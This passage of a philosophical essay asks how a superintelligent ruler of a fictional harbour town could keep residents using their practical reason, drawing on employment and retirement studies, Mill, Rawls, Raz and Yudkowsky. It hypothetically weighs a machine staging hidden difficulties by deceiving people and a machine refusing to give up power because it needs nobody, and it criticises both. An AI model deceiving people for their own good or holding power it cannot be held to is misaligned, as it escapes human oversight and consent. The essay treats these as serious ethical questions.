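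Mill gives a different reason to expect decay. He says that all but a few people in a generation need the prospect of some practical use before they will make a mental effort. Under a good despot, he thinks, a few scholars might still pursue science for pleasure, but everyone else would know about public affairs only as people know about a craft they have never practiced.

This seems false as a claim about all hard thinking, since many people study chess with nothing practical to gain. It is more plausible about practical reason, because hardly anyone draws up a household budget for fun. But Mill also says, in the same chapter, that whatever strengthens people's faculties makes them want to use them more freely. If he is right, people who were well educated before the machine took over might keep thinking because they want to. His gloomier prediction would then apply mainly to people like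 Nell.

### Work or cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether work does people good apart from the pay. The researchers recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had part-time work that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. A second group got the same amount just for answering a short weekly survey, and a control group got 50 taka for the survey. The workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, half of Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

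The workers scored 0.21 units higher than the control group on an index of mental and social well-being. Cash alone raised the index by only 0.06, which could have been chance. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, although the job required no mathematics. Hussam and colleagues think this was probably because the workers were less depressed. At the end, 66% of the workers were willing to turn down money to keep working unpaid for a short time.

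It is less clear why the work helped. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last shift, which suggests that they benefited from doing the job and not merely from having one. They talked to only slightly more people than the cash group, and those who had been most idle before the trial gained no more than the others. The best clue is that men who worked came to rate themselves as more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash rated themselves lower than before. But the experiment didn't vary most of these features separately, so it can't establish which mattered.

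The harbour town is very unlike the camp. The refugees in the camp had fled ethnic cleansing, 78% of them screened positive for depression, and they couldn't travel freely or earn a living legally. When a man there brings home wages, his family can buy food it would otherwise go without, so he may be right to feel more valuable. Nobody in the harbour town can help their family in that way.

The workers had also heard that their records would help aid agencies plan services, so the trial doesn't show what a job would do for people who knew it was useless. Hussam and colleagues cite research in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists had considered useless or alienating said their work was meaningful, but those people could assume that their employers had some reason to pay them.

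### Unemployment

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them. One woman, whom Hussam and colleagues quote, wanted her factory job back, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

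Jahoda later argued that besides wages, a job gives people a structure for their day, contact with people outside the family, a part in a common purpose, status, and regular activity.

Marienthal is good evidence for Arendt's expectation that free time doesn't automatically turn into reading. It is much weaker evidence about abundance, because the families there were poor and frightened, and they had lost their place in a society that expected them to work. The stigma of unemployment may do considerable harm by itself. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. They became more satisfied with their lives although they still had no job, presumably because nobody expects a retired person to have one. In the harbour town nobody has a job, so being without one need not embarrass anyone.

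*A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues, 2019) found that people in Britain who moved from having no job to working eight hours a week or less had better mental health, and that longer hours brought no clear further gain. People who find such jobs may differ from those who don't, but the result fits both the refugee trial and Keynes's guess that most people need only a few hours of work.

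### Retirement

Retired people don't have to work, and they usually have an income and no reason to feel ashamed. Researchers have tested their mental abilities many times, but the results conflict.

*Retirement and cognitive abilities* (Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues, 2026) used a German reform that changed when women could retire early to separate the effects of retiring from people's reasons for doing it. Additional years of retirement reduced women's cognitive abilities but did not lead to more diagnoses of cognitive disorders. High blood pressure, depression and sleep problems became less common, so poor health can't easily explain the decline. Bergschneider and colleagues suggest that the women may have had less to engage their minds. An American study, *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?*, found that local falls in the demand for workers substantially lowered people's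 cognitive scores over time, mainly among men aged 51 to 64. However, those men hadn't chosen to stop working, and many had presumably lost income too.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2023), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Function*, used data from 19 countries and found that retirees had better cognitive function than workers on average, though the effect varied from person to person. *Concurrent changes in sleep and cognitive function during retirement transition* reports that memory, attention and mental flexibility improved as people in Finland retired. In *Concurrent Changes in 24-Hour Movement Behaviors and Cognitive Function during Retirement Transition*, a Finnish study of 146 people, the share with depression fell from 18% to 10%.

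The Finns took the memory and attention tests every year, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But Bertrand Russell would have expected them to improve anyway, because he thought work was wearing people out. Changes in sleep didn't explain the gains, so if the Finns were recovering from work, they were recovering from something other than lack of sleep.

These results may be compatible if people first recover from their jobs and then slowly lose habits of thought that the jobs had kept up. In Finland, the gains in learning and memory were temporary. In slides published by CEPAR, an Australian research centre on ageing, White, Arp and Coe reviewed 62 studies and concluded that the effects of retirement build up over time and vary widely between groups. Many of the better studies measure people only at retirement or shortly afterwards, so they could easily miss a slow decline.

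Retirement also comes after decades of work, at an age when memory is often getting worse anyway, so we can't infer from it what would happen to someone like Nell, who has never worked or planned anything. Remembering a list of words is a much narrower ability than practical reason, which most retired people still use when they manage their savings or decide whether to move nearer to their grandchildren. If retirement does weaken people's minds, it does so while leaving them all these decisions, which the machine in the harbour town would also take over.

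### Money without conditions

Cash payments can free younger people from some work. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a trial that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one or two hours a week less than the others and spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure. They didn't invest significantly more in education or training, although some of the younger ones may have studied more.

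This result doesn't fit either tradition well. The money led to no obvious growth in talent, but people didn't give up on work either. They had good reason to keep working, since few people could live on $1,000 a month and they knew the payments would stop. An extra hour or two a week is too little time for anyone to master carpentry or lose the ability to plan. How people use the time also matters. Aristotle would count an hour of choir practice as leisure in his sense, but probably not an hour spent recovering in front of the television.

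### Leisured classes and a culture of leisure

People who inherited great wealth had enough money for life, often from birth, which no trial can offer. Keynes thought that most of those without duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to find a good way to live. Bertrand Russell credits the leisured class with nearly everything we call civilisation, but he says that supporting such a class was extraordinarily wasteful, because it produced one Darwin and tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything more intelligent than hunting foxes and punishing poachers.

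One Darwin may make up for a great many fox-hunters if we care mainly about science, but the fox-hunters are better evidence of whether leisure develops people's powers, because there were so many more of them. Neither writer counted anyone, and both were partly trying to provoke their readers. The gentlemen's position also differed from that of the harbour town's residents. Many gentlemen had estates to run, which required some practical reason, and their high status depended on having other people below them, so not everyone could share it.

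In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that would do deliberately what the leisured classes did only by accident. In the passage Hammerton quotes, this culture would educate people to appreciate literature, sport, nature, food, conversation and other "playgrounds for our souls". Bostrom supports the proposal with historical precedents and offers it as an answer to the loss of paid work, which he considers the easier problem. It is close to Aristotle's view that people have to learn to use leisure. It also partly answers Arendt, because plenty of amateur musicians and gardeners could still teach others what they know.

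In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) doubts that people would lose much without work, because he thinks only a minority find it meaningful. Many people like the company at work more than the work itself, and he suggests that an improved village life could provide that company. Agatonović (2025) argues, against Bostrom, that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically tied to work. Fewer of the Finnish retirees were depressed once they had stopped working, which counts against Agatonović's view. Chapman's view doesn't fit the refugees well, since most of them wanted to keep working even though their jobs brought them little extra company.

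### What a superintelligence could supply

People seem to use freedom from work best when they have learned to enjoy something demanding and have others to do it with. It probably also helps to have the respect of those others and some structure to the week. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and a superintelligence could provide some of them much more easily than others.

Education would be the easiest way for a superintelligence to help people develop their powers. It could teach every child for as long as the child needed, and it could make sure that pupils did the thinking themselves, unlike those who got answers from a chatbot and then did badly in the exam. The teaching would have to start early, because Keynes and Bertrand Russell both expected trouble for people who came to leisure unprepared. And if Mill is right that using a faculty creates a desire to use it more, people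 need to use their faculties before they can want to use them.

The machine could also give everyone a timetable, but this might achieve little. Hussam and colleagues gave some of the workers a calendar showing all their shifts in advance, which made no measurable difference to their well-being. That was a weak test of structure, because the other workers also had fixed days and heard about them week by week. Still, the unemployed in Marienthal could have written their own timetables. A timetable is easier to keep when somebody is waiting, as Joan's actors are when a rehearsal starts at ten.

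In shared projects, the machine would mostly have to leave the work to people. It could introduce a tenor to a choir that needed one, but if it sang his part whenever he stayed at home, he and the other singers would have less reason to turn up.

Status is harder to provide, because the machine can't make people respect one another. The end of paid work might help by removing the stigma of unemployment, but the refugees' experience suggests this may not be enough, because the men seemed to value themselves for what they did for their families. The machine could invent jobs and tell people the results were useful. Unlike the refugees' employers, it would be lying, and people who found out might feel worse than if they had never had the jobs.

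The machine could avoid the lie by really leaving some tasks for people to do for one another. A father might cook supper every night because the machine had agreed not to, and his children would go hungry until he did. He would have a reason to plan the meal and get home on time. But he would know that the machine could start cooking again at any time, and no trial has tested whether people still feel useful when they know that.

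## May a superintelligent ruler make people use their faculties?

A father who cooks supper every night might be glad that a superintelligent ruler has left him something to do. If he would rather sit in the garden and his children would rather eat the ruler's cooking, but the ruler refuses to cook because it thinks cooking is good for him, that would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. Someone could believe that idle faculties are a real loss and still think that a ruler has no right to prevent that loss.

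### Perfectionism as government policy

State perfectionism is the view that governments may promote good ways of living even when citizens disagree about which ways are good. The philosopher Steven Wall, who defends it, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it follows naturally from perfectionism in ethics. If exercising practical reason makes lives better, then, other things being equal, a government should prefer laws that lead people to exercise it. A town can encourage this without force, for example by subsidising a theatre or teaching debating, and Hurka considers coercion a clumsy way to do it.

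Joseph Raz's version, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), centers on autonomy. He thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. So he holds that governments should ensure people have an adequate range of good options, and that removing worthless ones may do no harm. Raz allows coercion only to prevent harm, including harm people do to themselves.

The residents of the harbour town make few decisions that affect anyone else. Raz's theory gives the machine a reason to leave them more of these decisions, because they are short of this kind of good option. It gives the machine less reason to interfere with Farida, because her long lunches with friends aren't worthless, even if her judgment goes to waste. But Arthur was arguably harming himself by letting his judgment decay, so on Raz's principle the machine might have been entitled to stop him.

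### The case for neutrality

John Rawls, Charles Larmore, Jonathan Quong and Nussbaum all want the state to stay out of disputes about how to live. They argue that people who reason in good faith end up with different religions and ideals, and so need political principles that all can accept. Wall distinguishes several versions of this neutrality, which would have different implications for the harbour town if the machine proposed that every adult make one serious decision a week without its help.

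Under one version of neutrality, a state may promote a way of living only if the people under its authority consent, so Farida could block the proposal. Another version requires only broad agreement in society. This protects dissenters poorly, because if everyone except Joan liked being passive, the machine could promote passivity. Wall similarly points out that a state hardly looks neutral when it promotes a religion most of its citizens share. Under a third version, a state may not justify its laws by appealing to ideals that reasonable people dispute.

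That rule about justification would become much stricter under deep redundancy. A government today can make schools teach reasoning without claiming that reasoning is good in itself, because workers need it to earn a living and voters need it to recognise a fraud. Once a machine has dealt with both problems, these uncontroversial reasons disappear, leaving only the disputed claim that reasoning is good in itself. Nussbaum could still say that people of any faith can agree to secure the capability for practical reason and let each person decide whether to use it. On that view, the machine would have to teach Nell to plan but couldn't make Farida plan.

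Neutrality isn't a reason to leave the town as it is, either. When the machine met each of Nell's wants before she could weigh it against another, it promoted a way of life, just as a strict boarding school does. Wall has proposed a narrower principle that perfectionists could accept, under which the state stays neutral only between ideals that we can't rank by reason. The machine could then stay neutral between Joan's theatre and a monk's prayers, and still conclude that Nell's upbringing was worse than either.

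### Respecting people's reasoning or their views

Larmore bases neutrality on respect for persons, meaning beings who can think and act for reasons. On his view, anyone who imposes a political principle on others should be able to justify it to them. Wall points out that philosophers understand this respect in two ways, which have different political implications.

A ruler that respected people's reasoning would have to leave their powers of thought intact, including the power to change their minds, and give them good reasons for what it does. Such a ruler may tell Farida that she is wasting her judgment, explain why, and adopt policies on that basis. It would also have a reason to educate Nell, who can't assess arguments about how to live until someone teaches her how.

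A ruler might instead respect people's views, correct or not, if they reached them reasonably and the views are central to who they are. Nussbaum argues that people's beliefs are so bound up with their efforts to make sense of life that a government that disparages those beliefs treats those who hold them as less worthy than others. Colin has the best claim to this protection because he tried both lives and discussed them with his friends before choosing. The ruler would have to respect his choice even if it could prove him wrong. Farida's claim is weaker because she has more of a habit than a doctrine, and Nell has no view for the ruler to respect.

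How many people this protects depends on how reasonable their views have to be. A strict standard covers only views that people would keep after learning more and reflecting critically. Nussbaum's much looser standard covers any view that comes from a person's efforts to find meaning in life. Wall sees a tension between the two, because a strict standard leaves many people's views unprotected, while a loose one protects nearly everyone's but has little to do with respecting people as reasoners. Even the loose standard might not cover most of the harbour town, since people who have always left everything to the machine may never have tried to find meaning in life.

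Respect for people's reasoning seems a better interpretation than respect for their views in a town with people like Nell, because respect for views gives the machine no reason to help her form any.

### What a wiser ruler changes

Many people oppose state perfectionism because they don't trust governments to do it well. Officials may have false ideas about the good, or they may spoil what they try to promote, as a government friendship program probably would. This objection is much weaker against a ruler assumed to be wise and benevolent. But residents would still have no way to check the machine's claim that planning is good in itself, and even a highly intelligent ruler might not be able to settle the dispute between hedonists and perfectionists.

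The argument from respect for people's views is as strong against a superintelligent ruler as against a human one. As Wall explains, the leading defenders of neutrality grant, for the sake of argument, that the state is right about what makes a life good. They think it would be wrong to impose even a correct ideal on people who reasonably reject it, so being right more often wouldn't answer their objection.

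Quong objects that perfectionist policies insult people by presuming they can't fully form, pursue and revise their own idea of a good life. Wall replies that treating people as fallible is no insult, since a state also presumes that some citizens are wrong when it enforces a disputed view of justice. When an official is a fellow citizen, part of the insult may come from his claim to know better than his equals. The machine does know better, and a chess player isn't insulted when an engine points out his mistake, but he might well be insulted if the engine started moving his pieces. Wall also notes that helping people make their own decisions seems less insulting than steering them towards particular pursuits. So the machine could insult Nell less by teaching her to plan than by pushing her to plan a play.

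Rawls also worries about self-respect, which he thinks requires people to be convinced that their plan of life is worth carrying out and confident that they can carry it out. An official announcement that passive lives are inferior could destroy Farida's conviction that her plan is worthwhile. But Nell can hardly be confident that she can carry out a plan, since she has never had a plan.

Manipulation becomes a greater danger as the ruler becomes wiser. The philosopher George Sher defends state perfectionism by arguing that every government shapes its citizens' preferences anyway, so doing it on purpose doesn't reduce their autonomy further. But ordinary governments do much of this shaping by accident, and a superintelligence never could, because it would foresee the effects of every school timetable and park bench. Ronald Dworkin wanted people's ideas about how to live to grow out of millions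 of free decisions, and it isn't clear how they could if one mind had foreseen all those decisions.

The same foresight makes it harder to respect people's reasoning. A wise machine could give Farida sound arguments for using her judgment, but it would know in advance which ones would persuade her. If it could as easily have persuaded her of the opposite, we learn little from her agreement. The machine could reduce this problem by publishing the same reasons for everyone, along with the best case against its view.

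### Can anyone impose self-direction?

Suppose the machine orders Nell to write a plan for the coming year and turns off her music until she does. She writes something down to get the music back. The order was meant to get her to form an aim of her own, but she is only trying to satisfy the machine. Using force can therefore defeat the perfectionist's purpose. Kant even denied that anyone could have a duty to make another person more perfect. Wall thinks this goes too far, because we can still give people good conditions for developing themselves.

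The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues more generally that an activity improves someone's life only if that person endorses its value. This is convincing about prayer, since an atheist gains nothing from kneeling under orders. Other activities may benefit people who don't endorse them. Wall imagines people with no opinion about art who go to museums because the government gives them a tax break. They don't endorse art, but they aren't alienated from it either, and they may benefit from the visit. Nell likewise has no opinion about planning, so mild encouragement might do her good. Colin has considered planning his life and rejected it, so encouragement would probably do nothing for him.

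The argument is weaker still when the goal is to develop a faculty. Children who practise the piano only because their parents insist can still learn to play. The machine can't impose self-direction on Nell, because decisions it makes for her don't count as hers, but it can put her in a position where she has to decide. If it stops choosing her holidays, she must either choose one or stay at home. Hurka similarly argues that Kymlicka's requirement counts against pushing people into an activity much more than against closing off a bad one, because people who lose one option can still choose among the rest.

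A superintelligence might try to answer the objection that Nell's aims must be her own by altering her brain so that she endorses planning. This would be the reverse of what it did to Ruth, and no better, because the machine would then have supplied both Nell's aims and her enthusiasm for them. For the same reason, it can't justify forcing her to plan by predicting that she will thank it later, if it can also control whether she thanks it.

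### Five reasons to require use

The capabilities approach asks a society to provide opportunities and leaves people free to ignore them, so it may seem to avoid these problems. The political philosopher Rutger Claassen doubts that it can stop at providing opportunities. In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), he examines Nussbaum's own exceptions and finds five grounds on which a capability theory may have to promote functionings, the things people actually do or are.

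Some people can't choose voluntarily. Arthur can't reason through whether to have an operation, so the machine would have to look after his health, not just offer him treatment. Others need training, so children in the harbour town might have to run the school kitchen for a term and eat dull lunches if they plan badly. A functioning may also support other capabilities. For example, the machine might require adults to practise checking its reasoning, because without that skill they couldn't make much use of their right to overrule it.

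Claassen's fourth ground covers people who want to surrender a capability. If Colin asked the machine to remove his judgment for good, it might refuse, or make him wait five years and ask again. The last ground is that some practices survive only if enough people take part. If the town has two hundred adults and its council needs twenty members a year, a rota would require each adult to serve one year in ten, which is more than jury service but not a life like Joan's. If twenty people volunteered every year, the machine would not need to make Farida serve.

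Claassen warns that these exceptions may expand until nothing is left of the rule. This could happen with practical reason. Almost every other capability depends on it, so a ruler could make people use it every day to support the rest. If disuse weakens it, a person surrenders a little of it with each idle month. If many people are idle, shared practices are in danger. A ruler who wanted Farida to live like Joan could call each demand an exception.

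To prevent this, a ruler should have to show that a capability is at risk and that nothing milder would preserve it. The technology that maintains Farida's judgment removes that risk, so only the need for council members could justify compelling her. A superintelligence could apply this test much better than a state, because a government that can't tell who is losing their judgment has to drill everyone or no one, while a superintelligence could exempt people who aren't at risk.

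### A powerful mind that limits its help

In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how a very powerful mind should help people without weakening them. He identifies two ways that help can do damage. It can be so strong that people get the same result whatever they choose. People can also count on it so completely that they stop trying, as some children with large trust funds do.

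He illustrates the loss of control with an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. Although 99.975% of the money comes from her own work, she would have had the same total if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, because it would have given her the whole million. A much bigger gift might interfere less. If the AI gave her $1,000,000 whatever she did, every dollar she earned would add to her total.

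| The AI's policy | She works | She does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give her $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Top her up to $100,000 | $999,750 | $100,000 | $899,750 |

The policy in the last row, which Yudkowsky doesn't discuss, suggests a way to run the harbour town. The machine could guarantee that nobody drowns or goes hungry and leave everything above that level to the residents. At present it raises every outcome to the best available, so Joan's work on the budget makes no difference. For her decisions to have any effect, the machine would have to accept a slightly worse harbour whenever the council got something wrong. A welfarist will ask what could justify that if everyone is already content.

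Yudkowsky considers whether the AI could lie about how reliable its help is so that people keep trying. He rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe they do. He is also reluctant to change people so that they don't relax when help is available, and would rather change their surroundings first.

Yudkowsky bases his own suggestion on legal precedent, which judges follow partly so that people can predict what courts will do and plan accordingly. A superintelligence might similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then stop intervening in individual cases. People would learn the rules and plan around them instead of asking for exceptions, as they do with gravity when they design aeroplanes. Yudkowsky allows that this may not be the best way of helping. One reader objected that good enough rules might be so complex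 that applying them would take an intelligence. That seems right about some rules, since a rule that saves drowning children must distinguish them from children who are diving. But a machine could enforce a few rules like this without deciding anything else.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent Minds run everything. When people there want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and it never tells them to work it out for themselves. The one need the Culture can't meet from within is their need not to feel useless, so it helps less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this can't give their lives a point, because the Minds would do the work better and faster, and because one day there would be nobody left to help. He also thinks anyone who needs rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible, rather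 than left in trouble to keep others busy.

He compares the Culture's citizens to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who fight a witch alongside a lion that could have beaten her without them. He thinks giving people "cute little roles" won't solve this. Either the superintelligences should keep out of the humans' way, or whoever creates new people should give them emotions that make them content to live alongside superior beings. In the harbour town, keeping out of the way would mean letting the council run the port itself.

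Yudkowsky also appeals to psychology in *What I Think, If Not Why*, which describes it as a known principle that people are happier when they steer their own lives. If so, even a welfarist ruler should hold back, unless the principle doesn't hold for people brought up like Nell.

### Which means are least bad?

A ruler that decides to act can use several methods, ranked below from most to least acceptable. The ranking takes into account how honest each method is and how much freedom it leaves people.

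| Means | Cost in honesty | Cost in freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Educating children | None, if teachers are candid about their aims | Some now, but more choice later |
| Offers | Low, unless the machine tailors them to be irresistible | Low |
| Defaults | Low, if people know about them | Low, if people can easily change them |
| Withholding help | None, if the machine means it | Moderate to high |
| Compulsion | None, if it is open | High |
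| Hidden difficulties | Severe | High, though nobody notices |

Education comes first because somebody has to raise children, and any upbringing will shape them. A child who learns to plan can still choose to live like Farida, but Nell's upbringing gave her no such choice. Teachers would overstep if they taught children to despise people who leave decisions to the machine.

Offers suit adults better than compulsion. The machine could invite Farida to judge a real dispute or offer Nell lessons in planning, and both could say no. But offers may have little effect. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people with an AI assistant used it mainly for answers, not hints. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Wall quotes, regards deliberately changing the rewards of people's options as manipulation. This worry is much more serious when the machine can design an offer it knows Nell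 will accept. It could limit this power by making the same public offers to everyone.

A default is what happens unless someone asks for something else. The machine now decides everything unless a resident overrules it, and Farida never bothers to. If it left her to plan her own week unless she asked it to take over, she might not bother to ask. Such a default would work through inertia rather than reasons, so it ranks below an offer. Still, the town has to have some default, and one that favours deciding for oneself interferes no more than the present one.

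People can ask somebody else when a neighbour refuses to help, but they may have nobody else to ask when the machine refuses, so withholding help can come close to compulsion. Withdrawing help suddenly would be cruel to Nell, who has never managed anything alone. The machine could start by leaving her small decisions whose bad results she could easily bear, and it should never withhold help in an emergency. The objection about compulsion does not apply when people ask the machine to hold back. Joan, for example, thought of telling it to ignore her calls from the cliff.

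Compulsion takes away more freedom, and the self-defeat argument shows that it can achieve only so much. But when it is an open duty, such as a turn on the council, people at least know what the ruler is doing to them, so they can complain and demand that it stop.

Hidden difficulties might get better results than any open method. The machine could secretly disable Farida's boat a mile from shore, with no real danger, and she would think hard because she believed that it mattered. But the machine would be controlling her through a false belief, and she couldn't object because she wouldn't know. If people ever found out, everyone in town would wonder whether each broken engine was staged. Although nobody gives Farida an order, this seems worse than an open duty to serve on the council, but it may not be worse than a harsh or lifelong duty. Consent matters here too, because people who ask for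 surprises, as players ask of a game master, aren't victims of deception.

Developers already face a small version of this choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, unless they have said they want to improve. The document also says Claude should care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest, which would seem to rule out hidden difficulties. If the test is whether people would endorse their reliance on reflection, Colin's reliance on the machine is acceptable, and Farida's probably is too. The test works less well for Nell, who can't yet reflect on whether to rely on the machine.

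### The despot who educates

With all these methods, the machine remains in charge. Mill thought such an arrangement couldn't last if the methods worked. He imagined a despot who leaves much of his power unused. This ruler allows a free press, lets people manage local affairs, and even consults elected councils, but he controls taxation and has the final say over the laws. Mill granted that this would remove many of the evils of despotism, because people could develop a capacity for public affairs. Eventually, though, public opinion would turn against something the ruler wanted. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or face a lasting conflict, which Mill expected him to lose.

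Education leads to the same conflict. Mill says that really educating the people would be the best excuse for a despot's rule, but that any education that aims to make people more than machines eventually makes them claim control of their own actions. His example is the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who were taught by Jesuits. Even that education, he says, gave them an appetite for freedom.

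Suppose the machine teaches the town's children to plan and judge well, and twenty years later forty of them ask to run the port. They would do it worse than the machine, and a ship might run aground. If the machine refuses, it has prepared them for a life it won't let them lead, and Mill would call that education a failure. It could avoid this by teaching only chess and music, but if it teaches people to weigh aims, they will probably ask who should set those aims. Mill may exaggerate how many would demand power, since Farida and Colin are both capable of exercising it and don't want it, but the machine would still have to answer the forty who asked.

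Mill's prediction that the ruler would lose depends on the ruler needing his subjects. A king needs them to collect his taxes and fight in his army, so he can't defy them forever. A superintelligence that needs nobody could refuse the forty indefinitely.

If the machine agreed instead, the residents would still hold their liberty "on sufferance", because it could take the port back. Mill describes people in this position as "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". He excuses absolute power only when it is temporary and the ruler uses all of it to remove obstacles to the people's freedom, as he thought Solon and Pittacus had done in ancient Greece. By that standard, the machine might rule for one generation, educate the next, and then shut itself down. But the residents would lose its protection, including against anyone who built another machine to rule them. A reader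 of *Amputation of Destiny* similarly defends the Culture's Minds, arguing that people need them for protection against those who would seize power.

The machine could instead stay on as a guard and promise to act only under published rules. People who fear only the abuse of power could accept this if the machine really was benevolent, but Mill could not, because nobody in the town could hold the machine to its promise. Residents who had learned to think about government would understand this better than Nell does.
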